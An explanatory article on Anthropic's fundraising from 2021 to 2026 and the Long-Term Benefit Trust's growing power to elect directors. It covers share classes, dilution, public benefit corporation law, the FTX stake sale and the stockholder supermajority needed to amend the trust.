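# How Anthropic raised capital under its Long-Term Benefit Trust

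## Shares, votes and the public benefit corporation

Anthropic is the American company that develops the Claude AI models. Between 2021 and 2026 it raised money from venture funds, Amazon, Google, large financial investors and finally the public, when its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Over the same years the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of up to five trustees with no financial stake in the company, gained the right to elect a growing number of Anthropic's directors, and since 2026 that right has covered most of them.

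Investors usually expect to choose the people who oversee how their money is used. Delaware, where Anthropic and most large American companies are incorporated, allows other arrangements, and Anthropic's fundraising is hard to follow without knowing roughly how they work.

### What a share carries

A share of stock gives its holder a claim on money and a vote. The holder is entitled to part of any dividend, and to part of the proceeds if the company is sold or closes with assets left after paying its debts. Stockholders use their votes mainly to elect and remove directors. As Anthropic explained when it announced the trust, the board selects and oversees the chief executive, whose team hires and manages everyone else.

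The Delaware Code's *Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice* subchapter sets the default rules for electing directors. A company holds an election every year, each share carries one vote, and the candidates with the most votes win. Under those rules, a holder with more than half the votes can fill every seat on the board, which is what people generally mean by controlling a company.

A company can separate a share's votes from its claim on money. The Delaware Code's *Stock and Dividends* subchapter lets the charter, the founding document that a company files with the state, create several classes of stock with full votes, limited votes or none, and attach different claims on money to each. Votes can also depend on outside events, so that one class gains power on a certain date or once the company has raised a certain sum. Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 151* recounts that the founders of Facebook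 and Google took shares with ten votes each, while the public got one vote a share or, in some cases, none. If a founder holds 10 of a company's 100 shares at ten votes each, and the other shares carry one vote each, the founder has 100 of the 190 votes.

Holders of non-voting stock cannot vote in the election of directors. But if a proposed change to the charter would harm the rights of their class in particular, the Delaware Code gives that class a separate vote on the change.

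### Selling new shares

A hypothetical company has 100 shares, 60 held by its founders and 40 by early investors. To raise $100 million, it sells 25 new shares to a new investor at $4 million each. At that price, the existing 100 shares are worth $400 million, the pre-money valuation. The new cash brings the company's value to $500 million, the post-money valuation. The new investor's stake is the new money divided by the post-money valuation, or 20%.

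The founders still have 60 shares, but there are now 125 in total, so their stake falls from 60% to 48%, which is called dilution. If the price was fair, dilution does not make them poorer, because their shares are worth $240 million both before and after the sale. The effect on their control depends on whether the new shares carry votes.

| | Before the sale | 25 new shares with votes | 25 new shares without votes |
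| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Founders: claim on profits | 60% | 48% | 48% |
| Founders: votes | 60% | 48% | 60% |
| Early investors: claim on profits | 40% | 32% | 32% |
| Early investors: votes | 40% | 32% | 40% |
| New investor: claim on profits | none | 20% | 20% |
| New investor: votes | none | 20% | none |

If the new shares carry votes, the founders lose their majority, and the two groups of investors, who hold 52% between them, can elect the whole board by acting together. If the shares carry no votes, the founders still choose every director, even though they own less than half of the company. The new investor gets a fifth of the profits either way, but might reasonably want to pay less for shares without votes.

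Headline valuations use the same arithmetic. When a newspaper reports that a private company is "worth" $500 million, it has usually multiplied the price of the newest shares by the total number of shares. Nobody has paid that sum, and the newest shares often carry better terms than the older ones.

Those better terms are typically the terms of preferred stock. Founders and employees mostly hold common stock. To the extent that the charter provides, preferred stockholders are paid first, both when the company pays dividends and when it pays out its assets, and common stockholders receive what is left. Suppose the new investor's 25 shares are preferred and entitle it to its $100 million back before anyone else is paid. If someone then buys the company for $150 million, the investor receives $100 million and the other holders divide $50 million. With common stock, the investor would have received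 a fifth of the price, or $30 million. If the buyer instead pays $1 billion, the investor does better to convert its preferred shares into common stock and collect $200 million. The preference concerns payment, and preferred stock may or may not carry votes.

Some investors start as lenders by buying convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares on agreed terms. Until a note converts, its holder ordinarily has no vote. If the company borrows $40 million on a note that converts at $4 million a share, the lender can expect 10 shares, whatever they are worth by then. If the share price doubles, the note is worth $80 million, and accounting rules can require the company to record the $40 million increase as a loss even though it has paid out no cash. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, traces an $80 billion paper loss in Anthropic's 2026 accounts to notes that rose in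 value along with the stock, in a half-year when the company's cash flow was positive.

Conversion can also shift control quickly. The legal blog post *Delaware Chancery* (2026) describes a deal in which two lenders offered MPower Financing $20 million that it urgently needed. As part of the deal, the company's debt to them converted into stock, and their holding rose from around 25% to nearly 85%.

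### The public benefit corporation

Lawyers have long argued over whether the directors of an ordinary corporation may give anyone else's interests the same weight as the stockholders'. In July 2026, Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears the state's corporate disputes, wrote in a ruling that ordinary directors must act "with the sole focus of stockholder wealth maximization" (quoted in Gadinis 2026, *Berkeley Law professor*).

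Since 2013 Delaware has offered companies another form, the public benefit corporation. Like any other for-profit company, it has stockholders, dividends and a board. But under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, its directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of those the company's conduct materially affects, and a specific public benefit named in the charter. The statute assigns no weights to these. According to the law firm Weil, nearly two dozen Delaware public benefit corporations now trade on public markets or plan to. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), an Associated Press story, names the eyewear seller Warby Parker, the insurer Lemonade and the software company Veeva Systems among them, all far smaller than Anthropic.

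Anthropic has changed its stated public benefit once. Willison (2026) compared the versions of its charter on file with the state and found that the earliest, from 2021, committed the company to developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity." Later versions replace that ending with "for the long term benefit of humanity." Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public, repeats the later purpose.

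Only stockholders can sue over how directors strike the balance. Directors owe no duty under the statute to the people who are supposed to benefit, so members of the public have no claim under it. Stockholders who sue must own, alone or together, at least 2% of the shares or, if the company is on a national stock exchange, the lesser of 2% and $2 million worth. Plaintiffs would need $2 billion of stock in a private company worth $100 billion, but only $2 million once it listed, so going public would let many more stockholders sue.

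Plaintiffs who meet that requirement must also overcome a safe harbour for directors. A director satisfies the duty to balance if the decision was informed and disinterested and was not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve." Unless there is a conflict of interest or the charter provides otherwise, a failure to balance does not count as bad faith or disloyalty, for which a Delaware charter cannot excuse directors from paying damages.

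The Court of Chancery first applied these rules to a change of control in *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*, a case about the financing of MPower, a public benefit corporation. Other stockholders claimed that the independent committee of directors who reviewed the deal had breached its duties. The court dismissed the suit for good on 29 July 2026 because the plaintiffs had not overcome the safe harbour (Morrison Foerster, 2026). It also declined to apply the *Revlon* rule, which requires directors selling control of an ordinary company to seek the best price. *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, a commentary on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, concludes that informed, disinterested boards with a rational purpose should enjoy significant protection.

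Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave the Associated Press an example of that protection. If Twitter's directors had thought Elon Musk was the wrong person to police the public square, they would still have breached their duties by refusing his offer, because it was so far above what their advisers thought the company was worth. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have taken that concern into account.

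The statute protects directors who want to serve the public, but the main outside pressure on them to do so is a required report, at least every two years, on how the company has promoted its public benefit. The board chooses the objectives and the standards of measurement, then assesses its own success. An outside standard or certifier is required only if the charter or bylaws call for one. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) groups the company's work under five aims, from solving the technical problems of AI safety to spreading AI's benefits to everyone. Experts told the Associated Press that Anthropic has wide leeway in deciding how to measure such aims. Gadinis is similarly uneasy about monitoring. He argues that companies often suppress the failures they discover, and that in decades of corporate scandals insiders knew well before outsiders did.

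According to the same Associated Press story, shareholders generally do not prefer the form, because it gives the board more power than it gives them. That seems right for any single decision, but less so over a year or two, because the stockholders still elect the board. Directors who turn down a lucrative offer for the public's benefit may lose their seats at the next annual meeting, and their successors can legally balance shareholder and public interests differently. Anthropic made much the same point when it announced the trust, writing that the form permits directors to consider the public but does not make them accountable to the public or align their incentives with its interests.

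### A trust that elects directors

Anthropic's remedy was to give some of the votes for directors to a purpose trust with no money at stake. In an ordinary trust, trustees hold property for beneficiaries, who can take them to court if they misuse it. A purpose trust has a stated aim instead of beneficiaries. Delaware's statute, which Counsel Stack reproduces, allows any declared purpose that is not impossible to attain, whether or not it is charitable. Because there is no beneficiary to sue, the trust's terms can appoint an "enforcer" to hold the trustees to the purpose, and the Court of Chancery can appoint one if nobody fills the role. By default, a general public interest in the purpose does not entitle a person to ask the court for an appointment. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who designed the trust as Anthropic's outside counsel, explains that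 the company can enforce it, as can groups of stockholders who have held enough of the equity for long enough.

Anthropic's trust holds Class T stock, which carries the right to elect and remove certain directors but no claim on profits. The trustees can therefore remove one of these directors for ignoring their concerns, whereas an adviser who was ignored could only complain or resign. The board and executives still decide whether to release a model or sign a contract, and Anthropic wrote that it did not expect the trust to intervene in day-to-day decisions. The trustees influence the company through their choice of directors, and through the directors' knowledge that the trustees can replace them.

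The company with 125 shares could have a five-member board and a special class of stock that earns nothing but elects three of the members. Founders with 60% of the ordinary votes could then fill only the other two seats. If the new investor's 25 shares carry votes, it has 20% of the vote for those two seats and no vote for the other three. The difference between voting and non-voting shares is therefore smaller, because ordinary shareholders no longer elect a majority of the board.

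In theory, investors will pay less for shares in a company whose board they do not elect than for the same shares with control attached. Shareholders seldom need their votes, but can use them to replace directors who waste their money. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (June 2026) suggested that the public benefit form by itself could lead some investors to discount the stock. Buyers of Facebook and Google shares accepted weak votes, but the founders who held the strong votes there owned a great deal of stock and lost money with everyone else when the price fell, whereas Anthropic's trustees have no such stake.

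There are also reasons to expect little or no discount. Morley and colleagues report that the founders believe safety and commercial success go together. If so, a board that takes the public benefit seriously need not cost stockholders much. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) compares OpenAI and Anthropic with Google's parent company Alphabet, an ordinary corporation. It argues that all three depend on investors because AI systems are expensive to train and run, so each ends up resolving conflicts in favour of financial interest. On that view, the votes stockholders lack are worth little, because the directors will do roughly what stockholders want whoever elects them. A full price for Anthropic's shares would be consistent with either account. It would also be consistent with investors having other protection, such as a preference in payment, a board seat of their own, a supply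 contract or a way to change the trust, so the terms of each deal matter as much as the valuation.

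## 2021 to 2023: the first investors and the creation of the trust

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic at the beginning of 2021. By May 2023 the company had raised about $1.45 billion through three rounds of stock sales and a separate investment by Google. Stock sold in different rounds can carry different voting rights, and most of the money Anthropic raised before it set up the trust came from investors who could not vote for directors.

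### The Series A and Series B

Anthropic (2021) announced its $124 million Series A on 28 May 2021. Jaan Tallinn, a technology investor and co-founder of Skype, led the round. Other investors included Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, investor James McClave, and the non-profit Center for Emerging Risk Research. The money would pay for research that needed a lot of computing power. Chief executive Dario Amodei expected to concentrate on research "in the immediate term," so the investors were backing a company without sales.

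The Series A investors also agreed to an early form of the trust. Anthropic disclosed in a footnote to its 2023 announcement of the trust that the Series A investment documents provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee," which would elect its first director in 2023. The footnote does not give the number of seats the committee would eventually fill, but the investors knew that a body other than the ordinary stockholders would come to choose some of the board. Over the next two years, Anthropic looked for weaknesses in the legal design and considered candidates.

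The Series B raised $580 million, more than four times as much as the Series A. SiliconANGLE's *AI research company Anthropic raises $580M in funding* (2022) dates the announcement to 29 April 2022, when Anthropic had about 40 staff. Sam Bankman-Fried, founder and chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led the round. His colleagues Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh took part, and Tallinn, McClave and the Center for Emerging Risk Research invested again. According to Fortune (2025), FTX invested $500 million in Anthropic, equal to 86% of the round.

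FTX's shares gave it no say in the company, though an investor that supplies so much of a round would normally expect a strong one. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* reported that Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, said in May 2024 that Series B stock carries no voting rights. The announcement of the round mentioned governance only briefly, when Daniela Amodei, the company's president and Dario's sister, said the company was working on the "culture and governance" it would need as it grew.

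Bankman-Fried and Moskovitz were both prominent funders of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long worried about catastrophic risks from AI. Bankman-Fried had backed several efforts to reduce those risks. Such investors may have seen a limit on stockholders' power as an advantage, so their willingness to accept one is weak evidence of what a fund seeking only a return would have accepted.

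### The sale of the FTX shares

FTX collapsed in November 2022. Its bankruptcy estate put its Anthropic shares up for sale to help repay customers.

The FTX estate sold its Anthropic shares in two batches. In March 2024, court documents showed the estate selling 29.5 million shares, about two-thirds of the stake, to 24 buyers for $884 million. The Block's *FTX to sell two-thirds of Anthropic stake for $884 million* names the largest buyer as ATIC Third International Investment of Abu Dhabi, which agreed to pay $500 million for 16.6 million shares. The trading firm Jane Street took 3.3 million shares for $100 million, and funds managed by Fidelity also bought shares. The estate then agreed to sell the rest for $452 million. BeInCrypto's *Bankrupt FTX to Earn $800 Million from Anthropic Stake Sale* dates this deal to a court filing of 31 May 2024. The second batch came to about 15 million shares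 at $30 each, Bitcoinist reported, and the largest buyer was G Squared, a venture capital fund, which took 4.5 million shares for roughly $135 million.

Both batches sold at about $30 a share and together brought in $1.34 billion, 2.7 times the $500 million FTX had paid. If the number of shares had not changed since 2022, FTX had paid about $11 a share. The $800 million in BeInCrypto's headline is close to the profit on the two sales. Some creditors disputed the sale because they thought the shares should benefit FTX's customers.

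A bankruptcy sale can transfer a large block of a company's stock to the highest bidder. The buyers of FTX's stake in Anthropic acquired a claim on the company's value, but no say in electing its board. The founders apparently also had some influence over who could buy. CryptoSlate's *Anthropic founders block Saudi Arabia from buying FTX-owned stake* relays a report that Dario and Daniela Amodei took little part in the talks but kept a right to vet buyers, and told the bankers not to sell to Saudi Arabia. The reported reason was national security, with Saudi Arabia's relations with China and its human rights record as background concerns. The founders evidently did not object to all Gulf money, since more than half of the first batch of shares went to the buyer in Abu Dhabi.

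These protections came from the terms of the stock and the founders' right to vet buyers, and they would have worked much the same way without the trust.

### Google and the Series C

Google's first investment became public on 3 February 2023, when Google and Anthropic announced a partnership. Mollman (2023), citing the *Financial Times*, put the investment at $300 million for a stake of roughly 10%, which implies a valuation of about $3 billion. Data Center Dynamics, citing the same source, reported that Google had invested in late 2022, which was around the time FTX failed. Anthropic also became a Google Cloud customer. Israel told TIME that neither Google nor Amazon, which invested later, holds voting shares.

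Anthropic had raised about $1 billion by then. If the terms Israel described applied from the start, only the $124 million from the Series A had bought shares that could vote for directors.

The Series C followed on 23 May 2023, according to Gunderson Dettmer's *Spark Capital Leads Anthropic $450M Series C* (2023), a notice from the lead investor's lawyers. The venture capital firm Spark Capital led the $450 million round. Google invested again, alongside the investment arms of the software companies Salesforce and Zoom and the venture firms Sound Ventures and Menlo Ventures. The valuation is less certain. ChainCatcher's *AI startup Anthropic completes $450 million Series C funding* (2023) cites an earlier report, based on unnamed insiders, that Anthropic had secured $300 million in March at a pre-money valuation of $4.1 billion. That was probably the first part of the Series C. If the full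 $450 million was invested at the same price, the round's investors received just under 10% of the company.

| | Made public | Amount | Lead investor | Valuation | Votes for directors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Series A | 28 May 2021 | $124 million | Jaan Tallinn | not announced | yes |
| Series B | 29 April 2022 | $580 million | Sam Bankman-Fried | not announced | none |
| Google's first stake | 3 February 2023 | $300 million | Google | about $3 billion, implied by the reported stake | none |
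| Series C | 23 May 2023 | $450 million | Spark Capital | reportedly $4.1 billion before the new money | on some shares |

The Series C was a better test of whether ordinary investors would tolerate the trust, because venture capital firms invest other people's money and have to earn a return on it. A couple of weeks before the round closed, Daniela Amodei said in an interview that Anthropic might be the wrong company for investors who cared only about returns, and that it was open about this when raising money. When Anthropic announced the round, it thanked investors for their support in developing "different approaches to corporate governance" and promised details in the coming months, which it published on 19 September 2023.

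In return, Anthropic created a new board seat for a director whom the Series C investors and later investors would elect. Yasmin Razavi, a general partner at Spark, joined the board in connection with the round. *Anthropic’s Certificate of Incorporation* (2024), by Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes the blog AI Lab Watch, reports that some of the Series C investors' shares carried votes and some did not. Stein-Perlman obtained the charter and its past versions from the State of Delaware.

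### One seat, then two, then three

When the Series C closed, Anthropic amended its charter to create Class T stock and issued it only to the trust. The stock gave the trust the right to elect one of five directors at first, then two, and finally a majority of three.

When Anthropic described the plan, four of the five board seats were filled. Dario and Daniela Amodei held two. Luke Muehlhauser, who made grants on AI governance at Moskovitz's Open Philanthropy, represented the Series A investors, and Razavi represented the Series C. The trust would fill the empty seat first. It would then take over Muehlhauser's seat, which the Series A investors had the right to fill, and Daniela Amodei's, which the common stockholders had the right to fill. In the end, holders of voting common stock would elect one director and investors with voting preferred stock would elect another. The early backers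 therefore gave up their seat, while the new venture investors kept theirs.

Anthropic's announcement mentioned milestones of time and funding, without giving the figures, and promised the trust a majority within four years in any event. The charter is more exact. A reader of Stein-Perlman's post quoted its definition of the "Final Phase-In Date," when the trust's right to elect directors reaches its full extent. It is the earlier of two dates:

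- the close of business on 24 May 2027; or
- eight months after the board determines that the company "has achieved $6 billion in Total Funds Raised."

The calendar date falls four years and a day after the Series C announcement, and it must have seemed likely to arrive before Anthropic raised $6 billion. The company had raised about $1.45 billion in its first two and a half years, and at that pace it would have needed more than seven more years to reach $6 billion. Instead it raised money so quickly that by May 2024 the trust was due to gain its second seat that July and its third in November, according to TIME, which had seen the charter.

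Under the funding milestone, each investment in Anthropic brought forward the day when stockholders would lose the right to elect most of the board. Anthropic reasoned that a young company often works best with simple governance and few parties to consult, but needs more checks as it matures and affects more people. The total raised is a rough measure of that maturity, and it is easy to verify, unlike the danger posed by the company's latest model.

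The definition left some discretion to the existing board, most of whose members the trust had not chosen, because the eight months could not start until the board determined that the company had reached $6 billion. But the board could have delayed the trust's third seat only until May 2027. If it had made the finding in December 2026, for example, the eight months would have ended in August 2027, but the trust would still have gained the seat in May.

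### Notice, information and the limits of a board seat

Class T stock also entitles the trust to advance notice of actions that could significantly change the company or its business. One provision, which Stein-Perlman dates from July 2024, requires Anthropic to give the trust five calendar days to intervene before a sale or transfer of stock with at least half of the total votes. He preferred a threshold of 2%, though he was unsure how much that would burden the company. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong by the pseudonymous writer loops, reports that a later version of the charter also requires notice before Anthropic transfers a sufficiently capable AI model.

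The trustees are entitled to notice of a proposed deal but cannot veto it, so if they object, they can act only through the directors they elected. While the trust had one seat in five, the other four directors could have gone ahead with a deal anyway. The right to notice therefore became much more useful once the trust could elect a majority of the board.

Under a separate agreement, the trustees can ask Anthropic for any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. Morley and colleagues explain that the company can refuse in some cases, for instance to protect customers' confidential information or to avoid an expense clearly out of proportion to the benefit.

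In November 2023, OpenAI's board, which had no duty to increase profits for shareholders, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. OpenAI reinstated him five days later under pressure from staff and from investors including Microsoft. During the weekend after the dismissal, Anthropic's investors and clients asked Israel whether the same could happen at Anthropic. He told them it could not. He later told TIME that one reason was that even the directors elected by the trust owe legal duties to Anthropic's stockholders.

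That answer presumably reassured investors, but it also suggests that the trust is weaker than a majority of board seats would imply. TIME concluded that the trust's directors would have much the same incentives as the rest of the board. This seems somewhat overstated, since a director whom the trustees can remove has at least one incentive the others lack.

### The trustees

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year of searching and interviewing:

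- Neil Buddy Shah, the chair, who ran the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Jason Matheny, chief executive of the RAND Corporation, a research institute
- Kanika Bahl, chief executive of the development charity Evidence Action
- Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, which studies AI safety
- Zach Robinson, interim chief executive of Effective Ventures US, which supports effective altruist projects

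From then on the trustees would elect their own successors. Morley and colleagues compare this to the way the directors of a non-profit hospital replace themselves. Trustees serve one-year terms so that their colleagues regularly reconsider them. The trustees must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive about new appointments and consider their views, but the company's executives cannot veto a choice. A Delaware trust institution also serves as an administrative trustee, with narrow powers meant to keep the trust under Delaware law.

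The trust was slow at first to replace departing trustees. Matheny left in December 2023 and Christiano in April 2024, before he took a post at the US government's AI Safety Institute. In June 2024, Stein-Perlman complained that the trust had replaced neither of them. Bahl and Robinson stayed until January 2026, when Anthropic announced the end of their terms and the appointment of Tino Cuéllar, a legal scholar. Later that year, Anthropic announced that the trust had appointed Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve.

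The trustees receive modest pay and may not hold equity in Anthropic. Morley and colleagues describe the Class T stock's financial claim as very small, because the shares are few and carry limited economic rights. The trust held 1,000 Class T shares until September 2026, when Anthropic merged them into one.

Outsiders could not check some of these rules, because the detailed ones are in the Trust Agreement, which Anthropic had not published as of early October 2026. loops pointed to a second unpublished document, a voting agreement to which the trust appears to be a party, and said it might require the trust to choose directors in certain ways. There is no evidence that it does, but the charter alone is not enough to rule this out.

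### Why Anthropic combined a trust with ordinary investment

Anthropic's case for the trust starts from externalities, the harms and benefits of a transaction that fall on people who never agreed to it. People living downwind of a factory, for example, generally cannot bargain with the company over how it affects them, as its customers, workers and suppliers can. Anthropic argued that AI might create externalities of unprecedented size, from national security risks to great improvements in health, and that laws and social norms had not yet adapted.

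Anthropic intended the trust for rare decisions with extreme stakes, such as whether to spend time checking a model for catastrophic risks when a competitor might release one first. Israel told TIME that the company with the best model gains by getting it to market quickly, but that its safety researchers grow more confident the longer they can test it.

Anthropic was worried about commercial pressure, but it sought investors who expect a return because it believed that useful safety research requires experiments on the most advanced models, which are very expensive to build. Morley and colleagues add that the founders believed Anthropic could lead on safety only if it also led in technology and sales. The company therefore needed large amounts of ordinary investment, and wanted a board that would not always put those investors first.

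Daniel Colson, executive director of the AI Policy Institute, a research group, warned in TIME that when the money runs out, Anthropic's directors might have to choose between letting the company collapse and compromising with a large technology company that could supply capital. Changing who elects the directors would not remove that choice. A director who believed that Anthropic's safety work depended on staying at the frontier would even have a public-spirited reason to accept the investor's terms.

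Anthropic called the trust an experiment and declined to recommend it to other companies until it had seen how it worked. Morley and colleagues called it a "modest experiment." Noah Feldman, a Harvard law professor who advised Anthropic on the early design, knew of nothing exactly like it and told TIME that even the best designs sometimes fail. The gradual transfer of seats gave the company time to correct mistakes before the trust controlled the board. The trust's designers also let a sufficiently large majority of stockholders change the trust without the trustees' consent, in case the trustees refused to correct a mistake.

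## The clause that lets stockholders change the trust

In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, its September 2023 announcement, Anthropic wrote that the trust had to survive attempts to get round it when the stakes were high, but that as an experiment it would probably need corrections. The company therefore outlined several ways to amend it. Anthropic expected the trustees to agree most changes with the board or the other stockholders. "Failsafe" provisions would also let "sufficiently large supermajorities of the stockholders" change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. A supermajority is any required share of the vote above a bare majority, such as two-thirds.

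A month later, the trust's designers, Morley and colleagues, described the amendment rules in a little more detail. They wrote that the trustees could amend the trust together with the stockholders. The trustees could also amend it with the directors, but only until the trust gained the right to elect most of the board, since after that they would have been asking for consent from people they had chosen. A supermajority of stockholders could also amend the trust alone, which Morley and colleagues describe as a safeguard for stockholders' interests. The same "harmonized" processes governed major amendments to the Trust Agreement, the charter and the main contracts between the trust and the company.

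Both accounts said the required supermajority would grow as Anthropic gained experience with the trust and its technology became more powerful, but neither gave a number. The description would fit a requirement of 60%, at which a few large investors might be able to remove the trustees over one unpopular decision. It would also fit 95%, at which almost any sizeable holder could block their removal.

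### The Transfer Approval Threshold

To change the charter's provisions on Class T stock, stockholders need a vote that meets the charter's "Transfer Approval Threshold." They can meet it in either of two ways, and both became harder in November 2025, one year after the Final Phase-In Date of November 2024. Stein-Perlman published the figures for both in June 2024, in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*.

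| | Before the first anniversary of the Final Phase-In Date | From the anniversary on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **First route (all three groups must agree)** | | |
| Voting common stock held by the founders | a majority | at least 75% |
| Series A preferred stock | a majority | at least 50% |
| All other voting preferred stock | a majority | at least 75% |
| **Second route** | | |
| All stock with general voting rights, counted together | at least 75% | at least 85% |

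Non-voting preferred stock does not count toward either route. The second route also excludes any votes attached to the trust's own Class T stock, so the trustees cannot vote against a change to their own powers. Voting common stock held by anyone other than the founders, such as an employee, counts toward the second route but not the first.

The percentages are of all outstanding stock, whether or not its holders vote, so not voting has the same effect as voting no.

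The share required from the Series A investors falls only slightly at the anniversary, from more than half of their stock to exactly half. These investors gave up their board seat to the trust, but holders of just over half of the Series A stock can still block the first route. The buyers of FTX's non-voting shares gained no say over the trust.

If the seven co-founders held equal stakes, any four of them could have given the founders' consent before the anniversary. Afterwards it would take six, because five would hold only 71% of the founders' combined stake. The real count may differ, because the charter leaves the definition of "Founders" to the unpublished voting agreement. The March 2025 version of the charter kept the same thresholds.

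### A worked example

Suppose a company has 100 shares, 70 of which carry votes.

| Holders | Shares | Part of the vote |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Founders, with voting common stock | 14 | 20% |
| Series A investors | 7 | 10% |
| Later investors with voting preferred stock | 35 | 50% |
| Employees with voting common stock | 14 | 20% |
| Investors with non-voting preferred stock | 30 | none |

After the anniversary, the second route requires 85% of the 70 votes, or 59.5 shares. Owners of 59.5% of the equity can therefore overrule the trust, whereas it would take owners of 85% if all 100 shares carried votes. The 30 non-voting shares may represent a lot of invested money, but their holders' consent isn't required.

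Non-voting stock also makes it easier to block a change. Opponents need more than 15% of the votes, which is more than 10.5 shares here but would be more than 15 if every share voted. The founders' 14 shares are enough to block the second route only because some of the stock doesn't vote. Before the anniversary, when the requirement was 75%, opponents needed more than 17.5 shares, so the other voting stockholders could have outvoted the founders.

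The first route requires fewer shares. After the anniversary, supporters need 10.5 of the founders' shares, 3.5 of the Series A investors' and 26.25 of the later investors', for a total of 40.25. Before the anniversary, they would need only just over half of each group's stock.

| Part of the equity needed to reach the threshold | Before the anniversary | After the anniversary |
| --- | --- | --- |
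| First route | just over 28% | 40.25% |
| Second route | 52.5% | 59.5% |
| Second route, if every share carried a vote | 75% | 85% |

In the earlier period, holders of just over 28 shares, about 40% of the votes, could have met the threshold if they came from the right groups in the right proportions. Stein-Perlman said the threshold was "pretty low" until November 2025, presumably because of the first route.

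Anyone who wants to stop an amendment has to block both routes. The founders can do this, and so can a later investor with 11 shares, who has 15.7% of all the votes and 31% of the later investors' voting stock. The employees hold a fifth of the votes but can block only the second route, because their stock doesn't count on the first. The Series A investors can block the first, but with 10% of the votes they need an ally to block the second.

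Selling new voting shares reduces the founders' percentage of the vote. If the company sells 24 of them to outsiders, the founders have 14 votes out of 94, or 14.9%, and can no longer block the second route by themselves. If the 24 shares are non-voting, the founders keep 20% of the votes, so raising money this way doesn't shift the power to change the trust. Stein-Perlman also noted that Anthropic's ability to create or transfer voting power might be important.

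Anthropic's seven founders may well have had a veto over changes to the trust. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026), the Harvard legal scholars Fried and Reiter cite a February 2026 report that each founder held stock worth $7 billion when the company was valued at $380 billion. That is about 1.8% each and 12.9% together. If all of this stock carried votes and at least 15% of Anthropic's equity did not, the founders had more than 15% of the vote, enough together to stop outside investors from reaching the required supermajority. The second condition seems likely, since neither Amazon nor Google held voting stock. Fried and Reiter also suspected that the founders might be able to block a change, but could not say so firmly because they regarded the size of the supermajority as undisclosed.

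### The directors' veto

Stockholders who reach the threshold also need approval from at least 75% of the board to amend the charter's provisions on the trust. On a board of five, that means four directors.

When the trust elected one of the five directors, the other four could approve a change over that director's objection. Once it elected two, the other three could not approve a change alone, so the trust's directors gained a veto before they had a majority. Anthropic's board later grew to seven directors, and the trust elects four of them. Under the same rule, six of the seven must now approve a change, so any two directors can block it.

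Stein-Perlman concluded that this would protect the trust very well against charter amendments. The directors hold the veto, and they owe duties to stockholders and might support a change that the trustees oppose. But the trustees could try to replace such directors before the vote. Fried and Reiter say the charter appears to let the trust remove its directors at any time, with or without cause, though they add that the Trust Agreement might restrict this.

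Anthropic said in 2023 that stockholders could act without the trustees' consent. This is hard to reconcile with the board vote, because stockholders would first have to persuade directors whom the trustees can remove. Stein-Perlman thought the description "odd and misleading" if it referred to the charter, and guessed that it might refer to the Trust Agreement instead. In that case, the Class T stock would keep its right to elect directors, but a supermajority of stockholders could rewrite the terms of the trust that holds it. They might, for example, install new trustees, who could then replace the directors.

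Nobody outside the company and its advisers can say whether the Trust Agreement permits this without a board vote. Morley and colleagues write that a single set of processes covers all the documents. This could mean that the board vote applies to the Trust Agreement too, in which case the failsafe would depend on the people it is supposed to guard against. It could equally mean only that the stockholder percentages match.

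Stein-Perlman also found two articles in the charter that, read literally, would make the trust's powers permanent and leave the Transfer Approval Threshold with no function. One appears to keep the Class T stock in existence until the trust chooses to convert it. The other, Article IV(D)(5)(a), appears to prevent Anthropic from taking away the holder's powers as long as the stock exists. Stein-Perlman called this reading "crazy," suspected that he had misunderstood the article, and set the problem aside.

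The 75% rule and the threshold protect the provisions on Class T stock, but a separate article determines who elects each director. Stein-Perlman first thought that Anthropic could disempower the trust by amending that article, then decided that Article IV(D)(5)(a) prevented it. Fried and Reiter also read this provision as protecting the trust's right to elect directors. They report that it stops Anthropic from changing the size of the board without the trust's consent, unless the board grows and the trust elects at least half of the new directors. Their reading makes the provision's general purpose fairly clear, but it does not settle whether a large enough stockholder vote can override it. Stein-Perlman is not a corporate lawyer, and he warned that he would probably miss a well-hidden loophole. His post also gives the article on amendments two numbers, IX and XI.

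### The argument over whether the trust is powerless

Stein-Perlman began looking into the clause before he saw the charter. In May 2024, he argued in *Maybe Anthropic’s Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (2024) that Anthropic had not publicly shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. Stockholders might never need to use their power over the trust, because the threat alone could deter the trustees from opposing them. He accepted that someone else might need power over the trust in case it collapsed or acted illegitimately, but he objected that outsiders could not tell how much power stockholders had.

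His main evidence was Anthropic's silence. He could not think of a reason to withhold the Trust Agreement, or at least its percentages, unless the terms were weak and would embarrass the company. One reader replied that strong terms might also be awkward because, after the turmoil at OpenAI, Anthropic might not want a public discussion of how easily its trustees could cause similar trouble. The reader also expected major investors to know the terms already, which makes this explanation less convincing, though it could still apply to staff and future investors.

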